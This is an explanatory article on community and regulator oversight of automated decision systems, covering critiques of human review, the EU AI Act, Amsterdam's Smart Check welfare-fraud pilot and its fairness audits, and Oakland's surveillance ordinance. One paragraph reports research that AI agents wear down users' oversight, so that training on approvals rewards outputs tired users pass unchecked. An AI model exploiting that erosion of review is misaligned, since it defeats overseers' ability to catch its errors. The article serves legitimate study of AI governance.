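# Community and regulator verification of automated decisions: stakeholders-in-the-loop oversight of AI

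## From a single human reviewer to outside checking by communities and regulators

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or that scores, ranks or flags them so that somebody else can decide. Employers use such systems to sort CVs, schools to score exams and lenders to rate credit applicants, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists all three uses as high-risk. Courts, welfare offices and child protection agencies also use them. The public body or company that uses the system is its operator. The affected people are those the decisions are about, many of whom never use the software. Stakeholders-in-the-loop oversight is a loose name for arrangements in which affected people, their representatives or public regulators check how the decisions turn out. The more common safeguard is to have a single employee of the operator look over the system's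 output.

COMPAS, a risk assessment tool for criminal courts in the United States, illustrates the common safeguard of a single human reviewer. The software estimates the likelihood that police will arrest a defendant within the next two years. A judge sees the estimate when deciding on pretrial release or a sentence, and is free to disregard it. Such systems are built from records of past cases, so unfair treatment in those records can reappear in the scores, and catching it depends largely on the judge.

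### The reviewer in the loop

Engineers call this arrangement human-in-the-loop. The phrase comes from the study of automated machinery, where a person supervises a process and steps in when something goes wrong, as a pilot does with an autopilot. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) gives the human two functions. The first is to catch mistakes. For example, if a clerk mistypes an applicant's age and the credit software rejects an adult as a minor, a person who looks at the applicant's photograph can see the error. The second is to answer for harm, because a person who will bear the consequences of a bad decision has a reason to prevent it.

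Both functions assume that the reviewer can tell a bad output from a good one and has some power over whatever made it bad. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and concluded that neither assumption holds up well. Twenty of the documents restrict fully automated decisions, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasize the official's discretion; Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision wherever a federal system is likely to have a high impact. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the word precisely.

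A ban on purely automated decisions is the easiest to get around, since an employee who clicks "approve" all day may be enough to satisfy it. It also doesn't apply to COMPAS, because a judge already makes the decision. Many of these laws let a person ask for human reconsideration afterwards, but that leaves the work to someone the decision has already hurt, who may not know the right exists.

Discretion is a more serious safeguard, but its value depends on how people use it. Psychologists have long documented automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine and stop looking for contrary evidence. London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were, according to fieldwork that Green cites. American judges tend to err in the other direction, often overriding recommendations to release defendants. They also often treat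 Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In experiments, explanations of the algorithm's reasoning, a remedy policymakers favour, did not help people use its predictions better and sometimes increased their trust in wrong recommendations. These failures are to be expected, since agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to notice its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction.

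The evidence on human review is mixed. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors, and people in experiments do better when they must make their own judgement before they see the machine's. Some of the experiments also used laypeople as reviewers, and officials may behave differently. Even so, an operator should not assume that review works until somebody has tested it in the setting where it will be used.

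Green's other criticism, which would hold even if reviewers were excellent, is that a human in the loop makes a doubtful system easier to defend and gives those who chose it somebody to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, representatives of the three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the detective had not bought the system, which the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

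The courts have offered similar reassurance. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But consulting a score is only useful if it can change a sentence, and in that case the court's worries about its accuracy still apply.

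Newer systems called AI agents make the reviewer's position worse. An agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing tools and taking actions as it goes, and typically asks its user to approve some of those steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws together earlier research, argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision needs. Users approve so many requests that they stop reading them. They also get less practice in the underlying task, and so lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. Experienced programmers, for example, come to trust that an agent will follow its stated plan, and assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. If developers then train the next version on those approvals, they reward whatever tired users will approve without checking.

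Much of this evidence comes from programmers and office users, so applying it to a benefits officer with a list of risk scores is a plausible inference. Mitchell and colleagues want to make individual review work better through enforced breaks, regular practice without the machine, and known errors planted in the output to test whether anyone catches them. These measures are sensible, but they still leave the reviewer's employer to decide what to buy and what to count as a mistake.

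### Justification first, then a public decision

Green would move the burden to that employer. Under what he calls institutional oversight, an agency could not use an algorithm in a high-stakes decision until it had passed two stages.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report that justifies the algorithm. Uses that violate basic rights are ruled out however accurate the software is, and Green counts police facial recognition among them. For other uses, the agency must show how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, based on tests of its accuracy and fairness, access to its code and training data, and the consequences of an error. If a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If little judgement is needed and the algorithm is trustworthy, it may take the main role. In mixed cases,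 people should decide by default, and the algorithm may play a part only if research shows that it improves the result. An agency that proposes human review must also show that the review improves the result, first in experiments with laypeople and then with the practitioners who will do it, and must plan to keep monitoring them after launch.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or a democratically accountable body accepts or rejects it. One existing model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, which since 2018 has required city departments to publish reports on surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. For state and federal agencies, Green's model is the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and must justify the final version in light of those comments. Courts often examine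 whether the agency has done so.

This gives responsibility to those with power over the system, which relying on a lone reviewer could never do. But the vote takes place before the system has made decisions about anyone, and it relies on a report by the agency that wants the system. The agency also does the later monitoring. Green concedes that robust public participation in such decisions remains an open challenge, and the two stages define no role for a claimant who discovers, a year after the vote, that the software keeps flagging the wrong people.

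### Society, then stakeholders

Rahwan had argued for wider oversight on different grounds. On his account, a human in the loop is enough when everyone wants the same thing, as passengers and pilots all want the plane to land safely. But when an algorithm controls millions of driverless cars, a change that makes pedestrians safer may put passengers at more risk, and no expert operator has the standing to decide who should bear that risk. Rahwan therefore proposed "society-in-the-loop", which he summed up as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract, the idea from political philosophy that power is legitimate when the governed consent to its terms. Society would have to agree on the trade-offs between values such as security and privacy, and on how to share the benefits and burdens. It would then need a way to monitor whether the algorithms comply with what was agreed.

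The monitoring is the hard part. Rahwan observed that lawyers and ethicists cannot always state their expectations in a form that engineers can build, and that engineers cannot always explain their systems' behavior in terms lawyers can judge. Even "fairness" has many mathematical definitions. One of the tools he described was a public survey that had gathered more than 30 million decisions about what a driverless car should do in a moral dilemma. The survey collected opinions about how cars should behave but provided no evidence of how any car actually behaved.

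Two Fujitsu researchers later brought the idea down from society to particular groups. Nakao and Yokota (2023), in *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions*, set out whom the designers of a decision system should consider, and what each group should get:

- Experts inside the organisation. Technical staff need statistical explanations. Loan officers, doctors and others who act on the output need explanations in ordinary language that fit their own responsibilities.
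- Direct recipients, such as defendants, patients and job candidates. They should get an explanation they can understand and a decision that is fair in the light of their situation and values, which may vary with culture.
- Indirect recipients, who feel the effects through somebody else, as a defendant's neighbours or a patient's insurer do. Public bodies should be able to explain to them why a decision is fair. Private companies, Nakao and Yokota allow, might not have to, because of trade secrets.
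- Regulators. They need enough information to audit whether the decision process is lawful, and decisions free of discriminatory bias. The group is a broad one: it takes in the European Commission and also ProPublica, the newsroom that reported racial bias in COMPAS.

The paper's abstract lists four groups and its conclusion five, presumably because the conclusion splits the experts into two. The groups want different things. A judge may want the most accurate prediction overall, while a defendant mainly fears a false positive, which here means being wrongly classified as likely to reoffend. Nakao and Yokota hope to reconcile such preferences by collecting them through online crowdsourcing and building them into outputs that everyone can accept. Under this scheme, the organisation still builds in the preferences, and only the regulators can check the result.

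So the label has no agreed definition. Rahwan's loop contains a whole society bargaining over values, while Nakao and Yokota's contains people whose preferences a designer should consider. The cases in the following sections require a stricter definition, in which affected people, their representatives or regulators check a system's outcomes.

### Consultation and verification

People can easily be included in the oversight of an automated system without being given anything to check. Suppose a town uses software to choose housing benefit claims for investigation, and assures residents that nine in ten of the claims it flags contain a real error. At a public meeting, tenants complain that the software seems to single out people with irregular wages. An official takes notes, but the flagging continues unchanged. The town has consulted the tenants, but it has given them no evidence to test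 and taken on no duty to act on what they said.

Suppose the tenants' association may draw 100 flagged claims at random and read the completed investigation files. If the town is right, about ten will be false positives, and chance would seldom push the number much above sixteen. The association finds forty. This is verification, because the association tested the town's assertion about the system's outcomes against evidence it could examine for itself, and the assertion failed. The tenants saw only flagged claims, so they still know nothing about errors in the claims the software did not flag. Nothing yet obliges the town to change the software, either. Amsterdam faced a similar problem when a citizens' council objected to its welfare-fraud model.

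Five questions separate arrangements of this kind, and they recur with every case below.

1. Who checks? An employee, a claimant, a trade union and a regulator have different things to lose and answer to different people.
2. What evidence do they see? A summary by the operator supports much less than files or data that the checkers selected themselves.
3. What test do they apply? An audit measures outcomes against a stated standard, such as a maximum share of false positives. Without a standard, the operator and its critics can look at the same figure and both claim to be right.
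4. What must follow from a finding? An operator may have a duty to act, meaning a legal or formal obligation to respond to the finding or carry it out. It may also be free to file the finding and forget it.
5. What did the system or its operator then do differently? Where there are many findings, the implementation rate, the share that the operator carries out, gives a rough answer. It is rough because a trivial correction counts for as much as a costly one.

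### What the EU's AI Act provides

European legislators have written parts of such checking into the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of what this checking depends on, the main rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It kept the general application date of 2 August 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, with updates to October 2026, confirms.

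| Provision | What it allows or requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 85 | People can complain to the authority that supervises the system | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Affected people can obtain an explanation of a decision | General date has passed, but the rules that classify the relevant systems start on 2 December 2027 |
| Article 77 | Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
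| Article 75a | The EU's AI Office can inspect certain systems | In effect; the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 |
| Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 | Classification and duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight | Starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) gives people who believe a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights the right to ask the operator for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and be based on the output of a system on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The rules that classify those systems do not yet apply, so it is doubtful whether anyone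 can rely on the right before December 2027. Even then, an explanation will cover only one person's case. It could show a claimant that the software had the wrong income on file, but not how many other claimants' cases it got wrong.

Regulators can investigate further. The AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the European Commission, may enter business premises, copy data and records, question staff and order access to the system itself. It may use these powers after a complaint, but the Act does not require it to. These powers cover only some systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. A welfare office's risk model would normally come under a national authority, and several member states had not yet appointed theirs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation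 Timeline* (2026). Equality bodies and similar institutions can request documents through that authority, which must get them from the operator where necessary. Until the duties for high-risk systems begin, however, operators have less reason to keep the documents these bodies would want.

A high-risk system that is on the market before the new rules start is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

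## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and its citizens' council

Amsterdam tested a welfare-fraud model called Slimme Check (Smart Check) on real applicants in 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. The city gave outsiders unusually good access to the project. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates reviewed the plans, a digital rights campaigner advised on the ethics, and journalists tested the results. The council told the city to stop in March 2022, but the city did not do so until November 2023, for reasons that only partly overlapped with the council's.

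### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker reads the application and can send anything suspicious to the investigations department. Investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and payment may be delayed until they finish. They find no wrongdoing more than half the time, according to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. His figure appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

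The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find errors in more of the cases they opened. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. People who receive too much benefit have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing these debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. Officials also wanted to avoid repeating a national disaster. Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits, and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. The government resigned over this in 2021.

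The city's data scientists trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so that staff could see what raised a score. The final version had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier applications for benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the team also tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further checks.

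When Smart Check flagged a case, one employee decided whether it needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third ruled on the benefit, according to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of its algorithms. Smart Check therefore had a human in the loop at three points, and a flag alone did not reject anybody. The city also gave staff training and work instructions to guard against automation bias.

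More than half of the past cases in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only around 7 per cent of people on benefits. The city also admitted to Lighthouse Reports that the label was partly a matter of opinion (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including citizens and representatives of interest groups, and could advise the city on work and income policy with or without being asked. City staff first presented Smart Check to it in the autumn of 2021. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, they explained the model's purpose, its data and variables and the bias analysis so far, then took questions. The members were still not persuaded after two further meetings. "We distrusted it from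 the start," one of them, Anke van der Vliet, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters.

In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. It argued that variables such as year of birth would build discrimination into the model, and that the city was running algorithms on its citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also called the project disproportionate, since only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

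That last objection would still apply if the software were better. If three applicants in a hundred are cheating, the city has to process the data of 97 honest people to find those three. Officials could reply that they were looking for mistakes as well as fraud, and that a caseworker already read every application. It is then a political question whether the extra intrusion is worth it, and people who live on benefits were a reasonable group to ask.

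The city continued the project and tried to fix the faults the council had raised. The team cut the number of variables, dropped age and others that might discriminate, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. The council took no further part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council's members would ever have agreed to the project, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved it.

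The citizens' council was consultative, since its members had no records to test and the city was free to carry on regardless of their advice. They also had to advise without the first serious evidence of bias, which arrived two months later.

### Four measures of fairness

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff then re-investigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. Although nationality was not an input, the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Other inputs evidently correlated with nationality. The model was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

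The city also tested its own caseworkers for bias, which operators rarely do before launching a system. Unlike the model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Comparisons like these depend on the denominator. A confusion matrix shows the possible denominators by sorting people into four cells, by whether the model flagged them and whether they turned out to be worth investigating. The cells can be reconstructed from the percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for the city's original model. They are shown here per 1,000 applicants in each group, rounded so that each column adds up.

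| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating (true positives) | 209 | 353 |
| Flagged, but not worth investigating (false positives) | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, and not worth investigating (true negatives) | 393 | 226 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating (false negatives) | 261 | 244 |

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness from the matrices. The model counts as fair on a measure if the two groups have the same value.

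| Measure | What it asks | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | All flags ÷ whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | When the model flags someone, how often is it wrong? | False positives ÷ all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | False positives ÷ whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
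| False positive rate | What chance does a blameless applicant have of a flag? | False positives ÷ everyone not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on three of the measures. The model flagged 44 per cent of blameless non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26 per cent of blameless Dutch ones. But the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that were mistaken, was higher for Dutch applicants. A city official could therefore cite that rate to defend the model while a critic cited any of the other measures against it, and both would be using accurate figures about the same decisions.

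The measures disagree because the groups differ in how many people the data counted as worth investigating, about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others. Call that share p. For any group,

flag rate × false discovery rate = false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − p)

If the city gave both groups the same flag rate and the same false discovery rate, the model would wrongly flag the same share of each group. But the false positive rates would differ, because 1 − p differs. If that share were 15 per cent, a blameless Dutch applicant would have a 28 per cent chance of being flagged and a blameless non-Dutch applicant a 37 per cent chance. All three rates could be equal only if the two groups had the same p or the model never flagged anyone wrongly.

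The arithmetic rules out equality on all four measures, but a model that starts out badly can improve on several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it writes that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. Here, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed three of the gaps, though it would probably have widened the gap in false discovery rates.

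The value of p is also in some doubt because it depends on labels that city staff assigned. If staff were quicker to label a foreigner's application suspicious, some of the true positives in the non-Dutch column are really false positives.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so every group should bear the same burden of them. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the predictions rather than the effect on vulnerable groups. The choice is defensible, but an honest applicant may care more about the false positive rate, and on these figures equal shares would still leave honest non-Dutch applicants at greater risk.

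### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted when the model learned. Among cases labelled worth investigating, those of people with a Western nationality counted for more and those of people with a non-Western nationality for less. For the remaining cases, the city did the reverse. Suppose the data held 100 people from each group, and 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western cases had the label. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 brings both totals to 50, which leaves no link between nationality and the label for the model to learn.

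On the earlier applications, reweighting gave the two groups almost the same share of false positives, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The original model was also more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and reweighting substantially widened this gap, which the city had not looked for.

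Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had been advising the city informally for nearly two years and thought the project had "unfixable problems". In a letter to officials, he argued that balancing the results by migration background would not protect women with a migration background, and that correcting for that group might still fail migrant women in certain postcodes. Such biases are hard to detect, partly because each narrower group contains fewer people to test.

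The pilot went ahead anyway. Members of the elected city council learned of it only in March 2023, and nobody asked them to vote on it. The model scored real applications from April to August, by the city's dates, and its flags could now lead to real investigations. The application form disclosed the algorithm, and applicants could opt out, but none did. The model assessed 1,582 applications and flagged 408, about a quarter, according to Çapkurt (2025), *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, a Dutch article on legal protection against risk profiling.

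This time the bias ran in the opposite direction. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Caseworkers had tended to make the same mistakes, but Lighthouse Reports offers no firm explanation for the reversal.

With only 408 flags, chance may account for part of the gap between women and men. If half of the flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22 per cent gap would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. A gap at least that wide would then appear about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes alike. The small number of flags may be why openresearch.amsterdam calls the bias analysis inconclusive, while Lighthouse Reports presents the reversal as a finding. Lighthouse Reports describes the gap by nationality as substantial, so that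 gap may be harder to attribute to chance.

The accounts also disagree about how well the model worked. On openresearch.amsterdam, the city says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Çapkurt, drawing on the city's evaluation documents, likewise reports that it selected cases more effectively than the manual process. Lighthouse Reports, however, found that the model's performance had worsened since the earlier tests. The pilot mostly produced more investigations, and a flag was barely more likely to be right than under the old process. If the model flagged more people and about the same share of its flags were right, it must also have flagged more people wrongly. The accounts are easier to reconcile if, by "fewer false positives", the city meant a slightly lower proportion of wrongful flags rather than a lower number.

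Lighthouse Reports notes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so both sides could compare it only with the caseworkers' earlier record. Lighthouse's account is still better supported, because it published the underlying data and can point to a likely cause. A model trained on cases of which more than half deserved investigation will overestimate how many ordinary applicants do, and a threshold of 0.56 will then flag too many people. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold, but the bias would have been harder to fix.

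### How journalists tested data they could not see

Lighthouse Reports had asked the city for documents, code and data in January 2023. In other investigations it had fought for more than a year to get such material, but Amsterdam handed over its code and documentation at once. The reporters could enter an invented applicant into the model and see the score. They could not count the model's mistakes, because that required records of real applicants, which European data protection law prevented the city from sharing.

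The journalists and the city agreed on what Lighthouse Reports calls remote access. The journalists designed the tests and sent them as code, city officials ran the code on the real records, and the city sent back only totals. These were confusion matrices broken down by applicants' gender, age, citizenship and parenthood, for the training data, the trial run on earlier applications and the live pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the arrangement as the first of its kind, to the newsroom's knowledge.

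Outside analysis has an advantage over reading an operator's own audit because the outsiders choose the questions. It produced the finding about parents, which the city had missed because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. That makes outside analysis verification in a way that the Participation Council's meetings were not.

The journalists had to trust the numbers they got back, which the city could have altered or invented. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, and its results largely agreed with unpublished internal reports. But when officials re-ran parts of the analysis, they could not reproduce their own split of the data into training and test sets, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain. Careless record-keeping is a more likely cause than deceit, but an outsider cannot be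 sure. Cryptographic proofs are meant to solve this problem. The arrangement also depended on the city's goodwill, and a less confident city might have refused.

### What ended the project

Five sets of people checked Smart Check in some way, and none of them had the same evidence or the same power.

| Who checked | What they saw | What they tested it against | What had to follow | What the city did |
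|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation Council | Presentations and answers | Citizens' rights, privacy and proportionality | Nothing; it could only advise | Removed variables and carried on |
| Hans de Zwart | The project as it developed | Scientific and ethical soundness | Nothing; he could only advise | Ended the pilot weeks after his final advice |
| The city's own analysts | The full data | Equal false positive shares | Cancellation if the bias stayed, as the team understood it | Reweighted the data, then ran the pilot |
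| Lighthouse Reports | Code, models and totals | Several measures of fairness | Nothing | Ran the tests; had dropped the model before the results came out |
| Elected city council | The final evaluation and a technical briefing | Political judgement | The final decision was theirs | Confirmed the end of the project |

De Zwart gave his final advice in early November 2023. He recommended that the city stop using Smart Check because it inevitably risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. Council members questioned officials about the evaluation in early 2024 and agreed with his decision on 17 April.

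The Participation Council's advice cannot have been enough on its own to end the project, since the city continued for 20 months after receiving it. Officials also knew De Zwart's main objections before the pilot began. Only the pilot data was new in the autumn of 2023. The team had always understood that it would lose the project if it could not correct the bias, and de Koning could no longer "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. But the data was not decisive on its own either, because he and some colleagues wanted about another year to refine the model.

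Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Most likely, the pilot data gave him the reason to stop, and his exposure to criticism made that reason decisive. The two sets of advice probably helped by showing him what the criticism would be. The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam gives participation more credit, noting that the politicians' concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. But the politicians could have shared those concerns without acting on the council's advice, and by then they had seen the pilot fail.

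The alderman's formal reason for ending the project was that the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission that had approved the project, objects that nobody can do this, and that the useful questions are how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise it. The objection is a good one, because the city had chosen a measure of fairness and then ended the project over a standard that no system could meet on that measure.

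Amsterdam went back to a manual process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, described this choice as "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center. Van der Vliet said that the council had always called the manual process discriminatory. The council got the result it had asked for on the model, but not on its wider complaint.

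By that time the citizens' council no longer existed, because on 24 January 2024 the city council had repealed the ordinance it was based on (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The explanatory note cites an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. Until a new system was ready, the city would consult organisations that represent benefit recipients, without an ordinance to back the arrangement. The members of the citizens' council had been the first to object, and they lost their formal position three months before the politicians confirmed that the project was over.

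### What the public register adds

Anyone can still look up Smart Check in the national register. The entry describes the system's purpose, the types of data it used and the steps at which staff reviewed its output, and it names the city's impact assessments. This helps people find out that the system existed and whom to ask about it. But the entry is misleading about how the system performed. It gives the status as "out of use", yet still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and picks out applications better than staff do. Those claims date from before the pilot. The Algorithm Register records a change to the entry in September 2025, almost two years after the alderman stopped the project, but the entry still contains no pilot results.

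Other entries have gaps too. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) found some in the register of an unnamed Dutch city. The researchers worked with eight people from the municipality, the municipal ombudsman and civil society organisations, and asked what they learned from the register about Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. Avola applies written legal rules, so it is easier to explain than a model that learned from past investigations.

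The outsiders still had many unanswered questions. They could see that residents could complain, but not what happened to complaints or whether anybody looked for patterns in them. The register recorded "yes" for whether the city had assessed the tool's effect on fundamental rights, but didn't show who had taken part or what they had concluded. One member of the ombudsman's staff said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

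The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment with the city's help. The answer to the question about how the city measured the tool's errors was that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. An ombudsman or a campaign group could get the same document through a freedom of information request but would be no better able to show that the tool was making mistakes. With eight participants and one tool, the study cannot show how common such answers are, but it shows that a city can fill in a register properly without anyone having counted the errors.

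Registers may do more good inside the organisation. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research that found registers have a "disciplinary effect", because officials who must fill in an entry have to take stock of their algorithms and the risks. They also suggest designing registers for expert readers, such as ombudsmen, journalists and civil society groups, since few benefit claimants will work through an entry about data sources and legal articles. Expert readers would benefit most if the Smart Check entry included the pilot's confusion matrices, which identify nobody and which the city has already given to journalists.

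## Oakland's surveillance ordinance, compared with Detroit and Allegheny County

In Oakland, California, the law gives a citizens' body a fixed role in reviewing surveillance technology, whereas Amsterdam was free to proceed whatever its citizens' council advised. City departments in Oakland must take new surveillance technology to the Privacy Advisory Commission, a panel of up to nine volunteers, before the elected city council can approve it. The council can still overrule the commission, and has done so. Detroit adopted a similar law only after years of protest over facial recognition. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, families have no formal role in overseeing the score that the child welfare hotline uses.

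### How the ordinance works

The council set up the commission in January 2016 as a result of a local campaign against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub at the Port of Oakland. The commission developed the surveillance ordinance over 18 months, and the council passed it unanimously in May 2018, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance Approved by City Council* (2018).

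Campaigners call this type of law Community Control Over Police Surveillance, or CCOPS. The ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, offers cities a model text in its *Surveillance Toolkit*. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, a study of Oakland, Detroit and Allegheny County, Pandey and Saxena (2026) count 25 jurisdictions that had passed some version by 2021.

Oakland's law covers devices and software that collect or analyse information about identifiable people, such as licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors and body-worn cameras. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the current procedure:

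1. Notice. Before staff apply for a grant or invite proposals, they tell the commission's chair, who puts the matter on the next agenda. The commission can support the plan, object, suggest changes or do nothing.
2. Review. Staff submit an impact report and a use policy. The impact report covers how the technology works, its effect on civil liberties (including bias "via algorithm"), its cost, the alternatives and its record elsewhere. The use policy is legally enforceable, and lays down who may see the data and how long the city keeps it. The commission recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff can go to the council without one.
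3. Approval. At a public meeting, the council considers the recommendation. It may approve the technology only if it finds that the community's benefits outweigh the costs, that people's rights and freedoms will be protected, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. Staff need this approval before they acquire the technology, agree to share its data or put existing equipment to a new use.
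4. Annual report. Each year the department reports on how it used the technology, who received the data, what complaints and audits there were, and whether the technology worked. The commission can recommend that the council keep it, end it or change the policy. The council then reconsiders its earlier finding, and if it sets that finding aside, the city must stop using the technology.

Departments may skip the procedure in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, or at certain events of 10,000 people or more. They must stop using the technology when the emergency or event ends and report to the commission at its next meeting. Within seven days, they must also return any equipment they acquired for the purpose, unless the council approves the equipment or allows more time.

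Anyone can sue to enforce the ordinance. If the city obtains or shares a person's data in violation of it, that person can claim damages of at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. A plaintiff who wins also recovers legal costs.

Green's scheme of institutional oversight ends with a public vote before launch and leaves later monitoring to the agency. Oakland's annual review requires elected politicians to decide again with a year's experience to judge by. Their test, whether the "benefits outweigh the costs", is weak because it sets no limit on misread plates or improper searches, so the commission and the council can read the same report and reach opposite conclusions.

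### What the commission changed

The commission has had the most influence over the city's general rules. It developed the ordinance and helped bring about a ban on facial recognition. CityLab (2019) credited its work with bringing Oakland and San Francisco close to passing the first such bans in the United States. The 2021 amendment extended Oakland's ban to other ways of identifying people remotely from their bodies or behaviour, and to predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved). At the commission's suggestion, the amendment also addressed how annual reports cover data sharing and the race of the people under surveillance.

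The commission's reviews of individual technologies have been less thorough, partly because the reports it receives contain little it can test. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) for 6 November includes one example, the police department's report for 2024 on CrimeTracer, a search engine for police records. Officers had run 204,750 searches from 423 accounts. The department said it knew of no investigation into misuse, but this is weak reassurance because it had carried out no internal audit. It could not give the race of the people concerned without going through tens of thousands of searches by hand, so it asked the commission to waive the requirement to report it.

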